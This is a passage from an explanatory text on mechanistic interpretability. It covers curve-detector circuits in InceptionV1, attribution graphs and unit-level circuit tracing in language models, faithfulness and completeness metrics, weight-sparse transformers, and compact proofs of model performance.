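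Researchers have traced ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1 much more thoroughly. Each responds to curved lines at a different angle. *Curve Detectors* shows how tracing a single activation can correct a label. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of these units showed clocks, so someone looking only at those photographs might have labelled it a clock detector. The researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the unit, then used feature visualization to draw what the contributing units responded to. The drawings showed curves in the photographs, which suggested that the unit was responding to curved shapes rather than to clocks as such.

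Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the unit's activations. Some images activated the unit although he had found no curve in them. The drawings revealed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers concluded that he had missed them. The drawings are some evidence of this, but they come from units that mostly detect lines and smaller curves, so they would tend to look curved even if the photographs contained no curves. It would be better evidence if a second person found the curves in the original photographs.

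Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then worked out how the network builds these units in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Striped filters in the first layers feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and small curves, which feed the ten curve detectors. The weights from a small-curve unit to a large-curve unit at the same angle form a picture of the curve, positive along the arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The weights from small-curve units facing the opposite way are negative along the arc.

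The hand-set weights that Rabiza cites tested this understanding. They followed the same plan without copying the learned numbers. The researchers compared the two networks on artificial curves with many angles and radii. The handmade units approximated the trained ones across the whole range, although they handled different colours and textures less well. This is stronger evidence than a successful label, because a mistaken idea about how the parts fit together would probably have produced units that did not work.

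The circuit contains around 50,000 weights, less than 1 percent of those in InceptionV1, and its ten final units are about a thousandth of the network's units. The researchers expected to spend a week on these ten units but spent months. Even this was possible because the ten are nearly rotated copies of one another, so one explanation covers them all, and units for tennis balls and Pomeranians lack this symmetry.

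Some details also remain unexplained. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights in the curve circuit whose role is unknown. In *Curve Detectors*, barely visible changes to a drawn curve altered a unit's activation by several standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical amount of variation across the dataset). The plan behind the handmade weights explains why the units respond to curves, but it would not predict these jumps, which could change the answer in a close decision.

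### Choosing larger pieces

A trace can be shorter if its pieces match the quantities the network uses. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the ten curve units each represent part of one quantity, the curve's angle. Even the sparse autoencoders that fill gaps between these units use a separate dictionary entry for each small range of angles. The researchers instead trained a dictionary whose entries are blocks of several directions, and one block stayed active for curves at every angle.

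A simple version of such a block represents an angle $\theta$ by two numbers, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Each direction gives a different pair. The researchers also found a component that works like $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. This pair is the same for 30 and 210 degrees, because doubling the angles gives 60 and 420 degrees, which differ by a full turn. This component explains why some families of curve units respond to two opposite directions, which *Curve Detectors* had described as echoes. With a block, a trace could contain one item, "a curve at 30 degrees", instead of the activations of several neighbouring units.

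Tracing is harder in the later layers, where single units are more difficult to label. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) linked dictionary entries in these layers by experiment. The researchers removed an entry's activation pattern, found which pattern in the next layer changed most, and looked for the dictionary entry most similar to it. One resulting circuit ended in an entry for dogs with fluffy white fur and two entries for dog legs. Because the procedure follows only the largest change at each step, it would miss most of a decision that depended on many small changes.

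### Tracing the next word in a language model

The most developed method for tracing single outputs comes from language models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, produce an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a model from one prompt to one next token. They do not trace the model's own units, because they consider too many of them polysemantic. Instead they proceed as follows:

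1. They train a substitute for the units, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns a large dictionary of items, but it reproduces the output that the units compute, and one item can contribute to several layers.
2. For the prompt under study, they record the difference between the substitute's output and the real output at each layer, and add it back as an *error*. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each earlier token.
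3. Every item's total is now an exact sum of contributions from earlier items, the tokens of the prompt, and errors. They draw these contributions as arrows.
4. They remove the items and arrows with little influence on the output, then group and label what is left.

In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths. Each ran from one of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through items that make that word's first letter more likely in the right position, to the output. Other items responded to the text being in the middle of an acronym. This is close to an account of a decision, because it connects the words in this prompt to this answer.

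How well the substitute represents the model is less certain. With ten million dictionary items and without the errors added back, the substitute's most likely next token matched the model's for 50 percent of prompts. The test was demanding because it used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Adding the errors back makes the match perfect by construction, but the errors are unexplained, so no path can be traced past one.

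The unexplained share of a path grows with each step. If known items supply 80 percent of the input at each of two steps, they account for only 64 percent of the path (0.8 × 0.8). In one typical graph, known items and tokens accounted for 80 percent of the important inputs when measured step by step, but only 61 percent of the influence from prompt to output.

Shortening the graph loses more. For another acronym, Ameisen and colleagues give the size of the graph at four levels of pruning:

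| Items left in the graph | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person might follow 27 items, but cutting the number that far leaves out over two fifths of the inputs. Published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers merge similar items and omit ones they find uninteresting.

The graph also leaves out why attention moved information from one token to another, because the method fixes the attention patterns in advance. In the acronym graph, for example, the word "National" had almost no influence, but the researchers suspect it mattered mainly by directing attention to the other words. Knowledge Atlas, a set of notes on the method, adds that the graphs are hard to read when an item's role is to prevent an output. This is a serious gap when explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another, since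 suppressing the alternative may be most of the reason. According to the same notes, only about a quarter of prompts yield satisfying insight.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode replicated and extended the method in a joint review, to which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath contributed.

### Tracing the model's own units

If Cammarata is right that most units in recent models have one main function, a substitute for the units may be unnecessary. In work that the research laboratory Transluce first released in November 2025, Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the units of Llama 3.1, which avoids the errors of a learned dictionary. To split the score, they replaced each curved step in the calculation with a straight-line approximation that is exact for the given prompt, then passed contributions backwards.

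The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 units that each contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, not counting 12 units they had excluded by hand. From these, the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Similar groups had appeared in an attribution graph of a different model.

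To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's first choice in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "states" group did not affect the first choice. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single unit was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

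These experiments are good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital. They do not show that the 23 units could produce "Austin" without the other 234, and picking units for their meaningful labels biases the account towards a simple explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

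### Measuring faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. For circuits, Arora and colleagues use a test that other researchers had developed. They replace every unit outside the circuit with its average activation and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. In one task, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". If $m$ is the average lead of the right verb over the wrong one, then

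$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that all the units are at their averages. Suppose the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing intact and 4.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9.

A second score, *completeness*, is measured by setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving the rest intact. If the lead is then 1.4, the score is 0.4/4, or 0.1. The ideal is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do its work. Completeness can reveal that a circuit is missing a unit even when its faithfulness is perfect. If either of two units can produce the output alone, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst result, because the other unit still produces the output.

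On these verb tasks, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. When the researchers removed connections instead of whole units, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. A list of 200 labelled units may therefore be accurate but omit most of the explanation.

Both scores are averages over many sentences, so a good score does not guarantee a good explanation of any particular sentence. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on each of two sentences. With only the circuit intact, the lead is 8 on the first and 0 on the second, and with nothing intact it is 0 on both. The circuit's faithfulness is then exactly 1, although it doubles the first lead and reproduces none of the second. Anyone who uses a circuit to explain a single decision should repeat the test on that input.

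A circuit can also produce the right answer by the wrong steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between outputs *behavioural faithfulness*, and reserve *explanatory faithfulness* for explanations that also predict the activations at each layer. One program might add 1 and 2 and double the result, while another doubles each number and then adds. Both give 6, but the first passes through 3 and the second through 2 and 4. An explanation based on the first program would be behaviourally faithful to the second for every pair of numbers but get its steps wrong.

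Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the model and in its error-corrected substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The paper also gives an example in which a shorter graph may be less faithful. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a substitute with separate items for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen items, each activating the next, and showed Copenhagen and Denmark items reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to items in the first layer, which is easier to read but would hide this reinforcement if the model works that way.

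### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace from the start. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every unit not needed for it, leaving a circuit. In one task, the model must close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text. Many of the circuits are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard, and each describes a whole task instead of one prompt.

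Sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the researchers doubt that anyone will train the most capable models this way. They report preliminary work on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. Until that work succeeds, a circuit in a sparse model explains only the sparse model, much as Wong and colleagues' refitted last layer belonged to a new classifier rather than the original one.

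*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicated the main results for the sparse models, but presents evidence that even these models' circuits do not match their real computations. This can happen because the pruning program looks for a small set of units that performs the task well. With the rest of the model removed, that set may perform the task differently from the full model.

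### How short can an accurate explanation be?

Some image classifiers can also lose most of their connections and still recognize a single category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* searched AlexNet for a separate circuit for each of its 1,000 categories, scoring connections by their contribution to the category and removing the lowest-scoring ones. The median circuit needed 5 percent of the connections to keep 85 percent of its original score on a test of how well it could replace the full network. Five percent of AlexNet's connections is still far more than anyone could read.

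Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) made the relation between length and accuracy more exact in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked what minimum accuracy one can prove for a network and how long the proof has to be. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which takes 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. Wherever this knowledge is incomplete, one has to assume the worst case.

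For one photograph, Network A's two labelled units put "cat" ahead of "elephant" by 3, and fifty unlabelled units each add between 0 and 0.1 to the elephant score. A proof that ignores the unlabelled units' actual values cannot rule out "elephant", because together they could add as much as 50 × 0.1 = 5. Suppose someone calculates forty of these contributions and finds that they total 1.4. The other ten can add at most 1, so "cat" leads by at least 3 − 1.4 − 1 = 0.6, which completes the proof but makes it forty steps longer.

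Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the many small errors left after the explanation captured the regular part of the computation. These errors had no pattern that a short proof could use, and the allowances for them added up from step to step. Most of the errors might cancel out in practice, but a proof can rely on that only if it calculates them.
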